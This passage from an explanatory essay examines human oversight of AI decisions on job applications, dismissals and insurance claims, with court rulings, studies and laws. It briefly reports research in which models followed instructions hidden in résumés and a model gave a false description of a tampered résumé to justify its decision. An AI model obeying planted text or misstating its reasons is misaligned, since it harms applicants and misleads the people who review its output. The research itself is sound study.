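A deployer can hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives this approach some indirect support, since participants favoured neither group before they saw any recommendations. It didn't test whether they would have stuck to those choices after seeing the tool's recommendations.

Judging a case before seeing the model's output saves no labour, so a deployer would probably do it only for a sample. A recruiter who judged 50 of 1,000 applications this way, at ten minutes each, would need a little over eight hours. The employer would learn how often an independent reader disagrees with the model. The sample would help the other 950 applicants only if the employer acted on the results.

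Reviewers could also be required to cite evidence from the file for every refusal, without relying on the model's summary. This would end signing in batches, because a doctor can't honestly cite a record that nobody opened. The corroboration rule in California's SB 947 is similar. Showing reviewers the model's reasons is easier, but Wilson and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance only with some kinds of explanation. The reasons may also be false, as Roy and colleagues found when a model misdescribed a résumé to justify a decision that someone had tampered with.

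But citing the record doesn't guarantee good judgment. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had found he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was how he found out he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor had cited the file accurately and still misjudged the claim, so some refusals need a reviewer who doesn't work for the insurer.

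A deployer can test whether reviewers are attentive by planting recommendations it knows are wrong. Wilson and colleagues ran a similar check with their unqualified fifth applicant. Participants picked him in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), although the tool never recommended him. The researchers excluded those rounds from their analysis, but an employer should be very interested in them.

Suppose an insurer plants 20 wrong denials in a day's queue and the reviewer catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. Planting 20 a day for 20 working days narrows that to about five points either way. The insurer can then estimate what it is missing. If the reviewer also correctly overturned 30 real mistakes over the same period, the queue probably contained about

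30 / 0.60 = 50

and 20 got through. This assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the insurer should copy them from past cases. It also has to remove them from the queue before a denial letter goes out to anybody.

Publishing how often reviewers overturn the model would let outsiders see whether the review does anything. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, so counting reversals should be just as easy. A rate close to zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking, and planting errors among the cases would show which. Reviewers might also start reversing a few decisions just to appear to be checking.

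Anyone who publishes a reversal rate should state whether it is a share of all denials or only of appealed denials. Customers who appealed won about 80% of the time, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures held for the same claims, 1,000 denials would lead to 50 appeals and 40 reversals. An insurer could then correctly report that 4% of denials were reversed, and a critic that 80% of appeals succeeded.

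None of this helps if disagreeing with the tool is too risky for the reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a case in which a specialist thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To overrule the tool, the specialist has to document and justify the decision, and may be held responsible if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the tool's answer may be safer for the specialist, but it could put the patient through an unnecessary biopsy. Staff who allegedly risked discipline for straying from nH Predict's estimates would have faced similar pressure.

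Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need to know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. These conditions come from expert judgment, not a trial, but PxDx as ProPublica describes it would fail at least the one about time. A deployer could make disagreement easier by requiring the same kind of written reason for accepting a refusal as for overruling it. It should also stop rewarding reviewers for speed.

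### When overruling the model makes things worse

Reviewers who disagree more often will be wrong more often. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions to a job test ended up with workers who left sooner. Results for language models in medicine are similar. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI systems can do better alone on complex medical reasoning tasks than people with access to the same systems. The article acknowledges that such tests cover only part of what doctors do. Doctors often have to find the relevant facts, all of which a test supplies.

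Whether a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes depends on how good the model already is. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*r* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

A reviewer who catches 60% of a model's errors can still do more harm than good by overruling its correct answers. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, about the rate for the best models on the invented claims in *InsClaimBench*, the threshold for net harm is overruling 15% of its correct answers. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls to about 3%. A reviewer who was useful last year could therefore do net harm after the vendor upgrades the model, even if they are just as good at the job.

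That calculation gives all mistakes equal weight. If the reviewer sees only refusals, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful acceptance, the limit for the better model rises from about 3% to 16%, so a fairly error-prone reviewer is still worth having.

The danger of bad reversals also doesn't justify preferring a reviewer who approves everything, since that reviewer costs a salary and changes nothing. A better response is to measure *c* and *r* by planting both correct and wrong recommendations among the cases, and to retrain or reassign reviewers who fall on the wrong side of the line.

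### New information, or someone to blame

Review is most useful when the reviewer can get information the model didn't have. An adjuster can ask for the missing invoice. A recruiter can phone an applicant whose résumé has a two-year gap and learn that she was caring for her father. A reviewer with the same file as the model can still help by reading it independently, but one who sees only the model's score and an "approve" button can contribute very little.

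The person who signs can still take the blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians checking each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). If a hospital buys a faulty tool and gives its doctors 30 seconds per case, it makes little sense to blame only the doctor who signed off. Abulibdeh and colleagues would put more of the liability on the organisations that design and deploy these systems, which can change the workload and the software.

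A signature can even leave the affected person worse off than an openly automated decision would. Wilson and colleagues note that decisions people make with AI often get less scrutiny than decisions AI makes alone. An insurer that admitted its software denied claims by itself might have to defend the software's error rate, but an insurer that puts a doctor's name on every denial letter can say the doctor made the decision.

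A deployer can tell which kind of review it has by checking what its reviewers do before they sign. If they never open a file, request a document or contact anyone, the review is only a signature. The difference matters most in firing, because much of the evidence isn't in the file. A manager who reads the model's summary of nine late arrivals and clicks "dismiss" knows only what was in the summary. If the manager asked the worker about them, the worker might explain that the bus route changed in March and that the supervisor had agreed to a later start.

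## What is a person owed before being fired or refused?

Some people would object to letting a language model fire anyone, even if it made fewer mistakes about workers than any manager. They say that a worker should be able to answer an accusation first, that somebody should be accountable if the dismissal is wrong, or that it is degrading to be fired by a machine.

The objections are strongest for firing because a dismissed worker loses more than a rejected applicant does, including the wage that pays the rent and a job they have built their life around. Firing for misconduct also tends to depend on disputed facts and intentions. Suppose a care worker records a visit, but her phone was two streets away at the time, so the agency accuses her of never making it. She may have lied, or she may have parked there because the road was closed. The record looks the same either way, and she is the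 person most likely to know what the agency should check.

Employers have traditionally held a meeting before dismissing someone for misconduct. Many countries' laws and many union contracts require one, though most private employers in the United States can dismiss a worker without one.

### Dismissal by software on gig platforms

Nearly all the evidence on automated firing comes from gig platforms, companies such as Uber that offer work through an app and "deactivate" workers by shutting them out of it. In the best-documented cases, the software applied rules or calculated scores, and none of it is known to have been a language model.

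In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases brought by drivers against Uber and a rival, Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. Software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary records.

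The appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber hadn't explained what its employees contributed to the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The interview gave that driver a chance to answer, and the court thought it made real human involvement plausible.

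According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Uber case, the court wasn't persuaded that the staff review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of staff talking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

Both companies also wanted to keep the workings of their fraud detection secret, partly so that drivers couldn't get round it. The court found this disproportionate given what the drivers stood to lose, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, one of whom advised the drivers' lawyer. Ola's drivers had asked for their "fraud probability score", among other things. The court said they must get enough information to understand or challenge a decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola case. Without that information, a driver accused of fraud can't explain the particular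 trip that looked suspicious.

After the drivers won, Uber failed to comply with the ruling. In October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it didn't comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Dutch data protection regulator went further in August 2026 and fined Uber €825 million for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reported that Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers who seemed to be taking needless detours or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. The Dutch regulator also found that a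 computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

Uber is appealing. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also says the regulator looked at "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", in a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026). It is therefore still disputed whether software alone permanently dismissed drivers over their ratings, but Uber doesn't deny in its reply that software alone suspended some of them.

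Workers' accounts suggest that mistakes are common. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) includes a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them. Most of the forty said they got no explanation or an inadequate one, and almost all struggled to understand how to appeal. Appeals usually went through the app or to call-centre staff who had little power to reverse a deactivation.

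Human Rights Watch takes the share of deactivated workers who were cleared as a sign of a high error rate. This share is better evidence than the success rate of insurance appeals, because it covers everyone in the survey who had been deactivated, not only those who appealed. But the sample was small and not random, and Human Rights Watch says the results don't generalise to other workers. The survey also can't show whether software or a person made each decision, because a driver locked out of an app usually can't tell. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) still describes these workers as "deactivated by an algorithm".

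The threat of deactivation also affects people who keep their jobs. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation*, a Nairobi driver called Susan says she accepts trips that feel unsafe because refusing them lowers her rating. She has been suspended several times. "It starts with 24 hours, then three days, then longer," she says. If she could explain a refusal and expect someone to take her explanation into account, she would have less reason to accept a dangerous trip.

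### Managers who ask a chatbot

Outside the gig platforms, the evidence is much thinner. Resume Builder, which sells résumé-writing help, surveyed 1,342 American managers in 2025. About six in ten said they used AI in decisions about the people who report to them. Of those, 66% said they used it to help decide on layoffs and 64% on dismissals. About one in five said they often let it make final decisions without human input.

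These numbers are weak evidence because the company benefits from attention and the managers described their own behaviour in an online poll. A manager who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a dismissal letter and one who asks it whom to dismiss might both say they used AI for dismissals. The survey makes it plausible that some managers consult chatbots about firing people, but it can't show how often a chatbot changes the outcome.

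No public benchmark seems to test language models on whether to dismiss a worker. The nearest is probably *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, published in 2024 by Huiyuan Xie, Felix Steffek and colleagues, which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of cases at the UK's employment tribunals. It contains about 19,000 cases. General-purpose language models did worse than smaller models trained on the task, though stronger general-purpose models have appeared since.

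Even a perfect score on that test would not show that a model can do the hardest part of firing, which is deciding whom to believe. The test takes its facts from the tribunals' judgments, which were written after a judge had heard the witnesses and made that decision. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone has to make it from two conflicting stories and perhaps a few emails.

A better test would give a model only what the employer knew at the start and let it choose whom to question. Actors or other models could play the worker, the supervisor and a colleague who saw part of what happened, and the testers would know the truth. They would have to count wrongful dismissals separately from failures to dismiss, because a model could avoid every wrongful dismissal by never firing anyone.

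### Someone who can change their mind

The main argument for a hearing is that people should be able to answer the case against them to someone who could be persuaded. A hearing brings out facts that aren't in the file, such as the closed road. It also treats the worker as someone with a say in what happens to her, which matters even when she has nothing new to add.

In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq examined whether a general right to have a person decide could be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the worry that machines don't treat people as individuals, or harmful effects on others. He concluded that none of these justifies such a right, and that people would usually do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which is roughly one made by a system that meets standards a court can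 enforce.

Huq is persuasive that a human decision isn't worth much in itself, and the decisions made by Cigna's doctors and Uber's risk team support him. But he wrote mainly about governments using machine learning to make predictions, and he thought the limits on machines should depend on what such tools can and can't do. His approach suits hiring, which is mostly prediction, but it is less useful for deciding what happened in the past, such as whether a care worker lied about a visit.

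A supporter of direct control might reply that a language model, unlike older software, can hold the hearing. It can tell the worker what the record shows, ask for her explanation and ask follow-up questions, all in the language she speaks best. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the AI interviewer covered more topics than the recruiters did. A nervous worker might also find it easier to explain herself to software than to the supervisor who accused her.

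An employer can test whether such a hearing is genuine. It could take 100 old cases where the worker had a good explanation that later proved true, and 100 where the excuse was false, and run each through the model with and without the worker's reply. If true explanations change 80 decisions and false ones change ten, the hearing is useful. If they change three and two, it is a formality. If they change 80 and 75, false excuses work almost as well as true explanations, and workers will soon find out. Roy and colleagues showed that this last danger is real by getting unprotected models to follow instructions hidden in résumés.

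Passing that test wouldn't be quite enough. The decision-maker often has to find something out, perhaps by asking the council whether the road was closed. An AI agent could email the council if the employer let it. A good manager can also accept that a worker broke the rule and keep her anyway, because her mother was dying that week. An employer could let a model make exceptions too, but would have to decide in advance how forgiving the model should be. Workers with similar excuses might then be treated more equally, though a worker whose excuse nobody anticipated could do worse.

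The usual case for automation, that there are too many decisions for people to make, is weak for dismissals. Uber argued that its fine was disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. If each had received a two-hour hearing, that would have taken

126 × 2 = 252 hours

or a little over six weeks of one person's time for the whole continent. The fraud suspensions would have added to this, and Uber gave no number for those. By comparison, a ten-minute conversation with each of 1,000 applicants for a single job would take about 167 hours. It is reasonable to expect a hearing before a dismissal and unreasonable to expect one before every rejected application.

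Sometimes the hearing has to come after the suspension. If a passenger reports that a driver assaulted her, the platform should block the driver at once and investigate the next day. A suspension is easier to justify if it has a time limit and the platform pays drivers it later clears. *FareShare* (2025) reports that some US states now require appeals and compensation for wrongful deactivation. It describes a tool for estimating drivers' lost wages, which the researchers built with the largest rideshare union in Washington State. In three months, 178 accounts were created. A union needs such a tool because a driver's earnings change from week to week, which makes lost wages slow to calculate and easy to get wrong.

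### Who answers for a mistake

If a model wrongly fires someone, it can be hard to say who is to blame. The supervisor only wrote the notes, human resources only approved the instructions, and the model's developer has never heard of the worker. In *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create this problem generally. People normally hold someone responsible only for what they could control or foresee, and nobody can fully predict what a learning machine will do.

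The company is responsible because it chose to let software decide. It would be just as responsible if it chose whom to fire by tossing a coin. It can be liable even for a mistake that nobody foresaw. The Amsterdam court and the Dutch regulator both held Uber responsible for what its systems did.

But a company can be liable without any person having to answer for the decision. A dismissed worker may want someone to look at her case again, admit the mistake and stop it from happening to her colleagues, and a company can pay a penalty without doing any of this. Money can also take years to arrive, if it arrives at all. The regulator's fine concerns events from 2018 to 2022 and doesn't compensate the drivers. A Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them.

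An employer could close most of this gap by naming, in every dismissal letter, a manager who can reverse the decision and must reply within, say, a week. BDK Advokati similarly reads the Uber ruling as requiring that the person who intervenes have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. If that manager can act only after the worker has lost her job, the model still directly controlled the dismissal, and she has gone without pay in the meantime.

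### Is it disrespectful?

Some people think it is wrong to have a machine judge a person, however well it works, because the machine doesn't understand what losing a job means. On this view, a company that lets software decide whether to fire a worker treats that worker like a replaceable part.

This is a weak argument about hiring because employers already treat most applicants impersonally. A recruiter who gives a résumé six seconds and sends a standard email shows the applicant very little respect, and it is hard to see why using a program that reads the whole document would show less. Someone who has suffered from a prejudiced manager might find being assessed by a program more respectful.

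The argument is stronger for firing because the two sides know each other. A worker who has been at a company for eight years can reasonably expect someone there to take responsibility for dismissing her and to tell her in person. People object for similar reasons when someone ends a marriage by text message, even if the decision was right. But this is mainly an argument about how the company tells her, because a manager could deliver a model's decision kindly, and many managers have delivered their own decisions badly.

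### What people say they want

In December 2022, 71% of US adults opposed letting AI make the final decision about who gets a job and 7% favoured it, according to a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 people for its report *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*. Yet 47% thought AI would be better than people at treating all applicants the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. Among those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, 53% thought more use of AI would reduce it and 13% thought it would make it worse.

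Many people evidently expect a machine to be more even-handed but still don't want it to decide. They may care about something besides equal treatment, such as a recruiter's ability to see potential in an unusual applicant. They may also have pictured cruder software, since the survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Whether people think an algorithm's decision is fair also depends on what is being decided. In an experiment reported in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee described workplace decisions to participants and varied whether a manager or an algorithm had made them. Participants thought both were equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but thought the algorithm was less fair for hiring and evaluating workers.

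Most applicants picked the AI interviewer when Jabarian and Henkel gave them the choice. That result is compatible with Pew's survey, because a human recruiter still made the hiring decision. Many people may be happy to talk to a machine as long as a person makes the decision.

None of these studies asked people to choose between a manager known to be biased and a machine shown to be fairer. An employer could learn more by letting workers who face dismissal choose which of the two decides their case. The employer would have to tell them how often each had wrongly dismissed someone, and few employers know that about their managers.

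### When every employer uses the same model

Another objection applies when many employers use the same model. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary refusal by one employer doesn't usually wrong the applicant in any special way. Employers often turn down good people for odd reasons, and those people apply elsewhere. Arbitrary refusal becomes a serious moral concern when the same system, or several built on the same data, shuts someone out of a wide range of jobs.

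Suppose the same 1,000 qualified people apply to ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful refusals whichever models the employers use, but the choice of models affects who is refused.

| Models in use | Wrongful refusals in total | People refused by all ten employers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models | 1,000 | almost certainly none |
| Two unrelated models, five employers each | 1,000 | about 10 |
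| One model | 1,000 | 100 |

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly refuses 100 of them. If the ten models are unrelated, the average applicant is wrongly refused once and gets a fair chance at the other nine employers. If all ten employers use the same model, the same 100 people can't get an interview anywhere, while the other 900 are never wrongly refused. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases.

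Using models from different companies may help less than the table suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their developers and designs differed.

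The 60% figure measures agreement on wrong answers and doesn't translate directly into refusals. But if the second of two models refused 60 of the 100 people whom the first wrongly refused, all ten employers would refuse the same 60 people instead of the same 10. Employers that buy the most accurate models could make fewer mistakes overall and still concentrate them on the same applicants.

However, the models that Gao and colleagues tested advanced very different shares of applicants, and employers write their own instructions and look for different things. These differences are only partly reassuring, because a strict model may refuse everyone a lenient one refuses and many others too.

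A borderline applicant can get different results from two runs of the same model, so some arbitrary refusals won't repeat even when every employer uses that model. That protection disappears if a vendor processes each résumé once and sells the result to everyone. Nghiem and colleagues found that a name could occasionally change a summary's assessment of an applicant, although 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name. If ten employers received the same summary, one arbitrary sentence could lead all ten to reject the applicant, and none of them would see what had caused that sentence.

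Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add some randomness. Suppose each of the ten employers interviewed a random 5% of the people its model refused. Someone whom the model wrongly refused everywhere would then get at least one interview with a probability of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

That is a large improvement for the applicant, but it means more work for the employer. In the earlier example of a screener that rejects 820 people, ten of them qualified, a 5% lottery would add 41 interviews and have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Employers might do this to learn which qualified applicants their model rejects, which they can't find out any other way, but few would do it out of kindness to applicants.

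### A dented car and a cancer treatment

These arguments have little force for a small property claim. If a model refuses to pay $400 for a dented door, the claimant can send a better photograph afterwards, and a payment three weeks late makes up for most of the harm. The insurer signed the contract, so the claimant knows whom to hold responsible. Few people would find it degrading for software to assess a door. Correlated errors matter less too, since the claimant usually has only one insurer to ask. The claimant needs an easy way to reach somebody who can reverse the refusal.

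A refusal of cancer treatment is different because a later payment can't give the patient back the months she lost. The insurer has to hear from the doctor and the patient before the refusal takes effect, because they know things the file may not contain. As with a dismissal, the reason for a hearing is what the person would lose while waiting for someone to correct a mistake.

Job applications fall between the two. One refusal does limited harm, and an employer can't hold a hearing for each of 1,000 applicants. But if every employer in town refuses the same person, that person can lose their livelihood as surely as if they had been fired.

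The size of a claim is an imperfect guide to how much harm a refusal does. In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers said they couldn't cover a $400 emergency expense. If one of them drives for a living and a dent stops the car door from closing, refusing a small repair claim could leave that driver without an income.

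## What does the law allow?

An employer in Ohio can let a language model reject job applicants without anyone reading their files, as long as the results don't break discrimination law. An employer in Germany needs a legal exception to do the same. From July 2027, an employer in California will have to involve a person before it fires an employee, but it can still leave much of its hiring to software.

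Few of these laws mention language models. Most cover automated decisions in general, so the same rules apply to an old scoring formula and a new chatbot. The table shows how the main rules treated direct control in December 2026.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Effect on direct control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Firing and disciplining employees | Forbids it | Starts 1 July 2027 |
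| EU Platform Work Directive | Suspending and dismissing gig workers | Forbids it | Four of 27 countries met the deadline |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Hiring, firing and claims | Forbids it, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Hiring and firing | Requires human oversight of the system | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Requires notice and a bias audit | Enforced since 2023 |
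| Illinois's HB 3773 | Hiring and firing | Requires notice | In force since January 2026 |
| Health insurance laws in several US states | Denials for lack of medical necessity | Forbid it for denials, allow it for approvals | Varies by state |
| US states' general claims-handling laws | Property and car claims | Generally allow it | In force |

### Firing in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer can't use the output if the person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate,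 incomplete or misleading.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If a reviewer opens the employee's file and finds she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to fire her.

But the law doesn't require the reviewer to look beyond the data that the software used. In the case of the care worker whose phone was two streets away from the visit she recorded, a reviewer could confirm the phone's position in the location log and approve the dismissal without asking her about the closed road. Interviews are only one of the options, and the law doesn't require a hearing. It rules out dismissal with no person involved, but a fairly limited review might satisfy it.

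National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will also argue about that word. Suppose a model recommends dismissing a warehouse picker, and a manager reads two of the six warnings it cites and agrees. She could honestly say that the model was her main reason, or that it only prompted her to look. The burden of proof helps the worker here. Once somebody shows that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software, or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

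A company that dismisses an employee mainly because of a system's output must tell them so in a separate notice, with contact details for a person who can explain more. The employee can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. Asking would help the care worker find out about the location log, but only after she had lost her job.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, it costs $120, so on the penalty alone an employer saves money by skipping the review unless its chance of being caught is above

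$120 / $500 = 24%

The state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court, so the risk is larger. Workers can't sue under the law, but National Law Review expects some to try through a separate California statute that lets employees enforce the labour code on the state's behalf.

The law is weaker than its supporters first wanted. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions let workers sue for damages, covered the deactivation of gig workers and entitled people to a copy of their data from the last 12 months. Unions can also waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

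SB 947 does not cover hiring. A broader bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered virtually all employment decisions and included independent contractors, according to National Law Review (2026). For job applicants, SB 7 would mostly have required employers to tell them about the software, although some accounts give the impression that it would have stopped software from rejecting them. Its ban on relying solely on automated systems applied to discipline and dismissal, according to *Robo Boss Rejection* (Karasik, 2025), an article from the law firm Duane Morris.

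### Firing in the European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms such as Uber. Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". A platform that suspected a driver of fraud would therefore need a person to decide to block the account, even briefly.

The directive is also more specific than SB 947 about who the reviewer should be. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing that job, which protects reviewers who disagree with the software, at least on paper.

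A platform that closes a worker's account must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a contact person to discuss them with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Regulators can impose fines up to the maximum under EU data protection law, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

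For hiring, the directive only requires platforms to tell applicants about any automated system before the selection starts, including the main factors it considers and how much weight each one has.

An EU directive doesn't bind companies until a country writes it into national law, and most countries are late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear some countries will use the change to weaken existing labour law.

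Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to court. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive, on whistleblowers. Until the other countries act, their gig workers depend on the same data protection law as everyone else in the EU.

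### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly qualifies. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the automatic rejection of a job application probably qualifies too.

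There are three exceptions. A company can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the company must still let the person give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

The contract exception could be important in hiring. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities described a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. They thought it might be necessary to sift out irrelevant ones fully automatically, because people couldn't practically do it. A rejected applicant could then ask for a person to look again. An employer with 200 applications would find that much harder to argue.

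A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each result. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

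SCHUFA's software was an older scoring system, but the reasoning also fits language models that score résumés. Suppose a vendor's model gives an applicant 41 out of 100 and the employer hardly ever interviews anyone below 60. The vendor may have made an automated decision about that applicant, even if a recruiter clicked "reject". The same could be true when recruiters read only the top 40 names on a list of 1,000, though the Court of Justice has not settled that.

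The ruling is consistent with the Amsterdam court's decision on Uber's fraud checks, in which the court gave little weight to a staff signature without evidence of what the staff had contributed. So under EU law, a company can't safely treat a decision as human just because a person's name is on it.

The EU AI Act classifies software for recruitment and dismissal as high-risk and requires employers to assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. Providers have to design the software so that these people can override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much. The act doesn't require a person to decide every case. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027.

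### Hiring in the United States

No general federal law requires a person to decide on a job application, and state and city rules mostly concern notice and discrimination.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it each year for differences between groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. It can keep using a tool that did badly in the audit, but might then face a discrimination suit. The law covers only tools that replace a person's judgment or substantially assist it, and the city's rules define "substantially assist" so narrowly that an employer can often argue that its tool isn't covered.

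Illinois bans employers from using AI in hiring, firing and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The law doesn't require human review. Texas bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, so a worse result for one group isn't enough to break its law.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which originally entitled rejected applicants to reasons and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026. National Law Review's article on SB 947 still listed Colorado among the places that restrict automated employment decisions, but the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to what employers there must do now.

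California's privacy regulations partly fill the gap that SB 947 leaves in hiring. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human decisions about hiring must tell applicants beforehand and generally let them opt out. Employers don't have to offer the opt-out if they let applicants appeal to a person who can change the result. They also don't have to offer it if they use the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and make sure that it works as intended and doesn't discriminate. SB 947 expressly leaves these regulations in place.

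### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday. He said its screening software had rejected him for 80 to 100 jobs. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Three other applicants have since joined the suit. The case concerns AI screening tools in general, and the claims don't depend on whether the tools use a language model.

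Workday doesn't employ these applicants, so the court had to decide whether they could sue it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification. In 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40.

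The latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026, after Workday argued that California's discrimination law shouldn't apply to people outside the state who had applied for jobs outside it. Judge Lin let their claims continue because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026). If that reasoning holds, a rejected applicant in Texas could sue a California vendor under California law.

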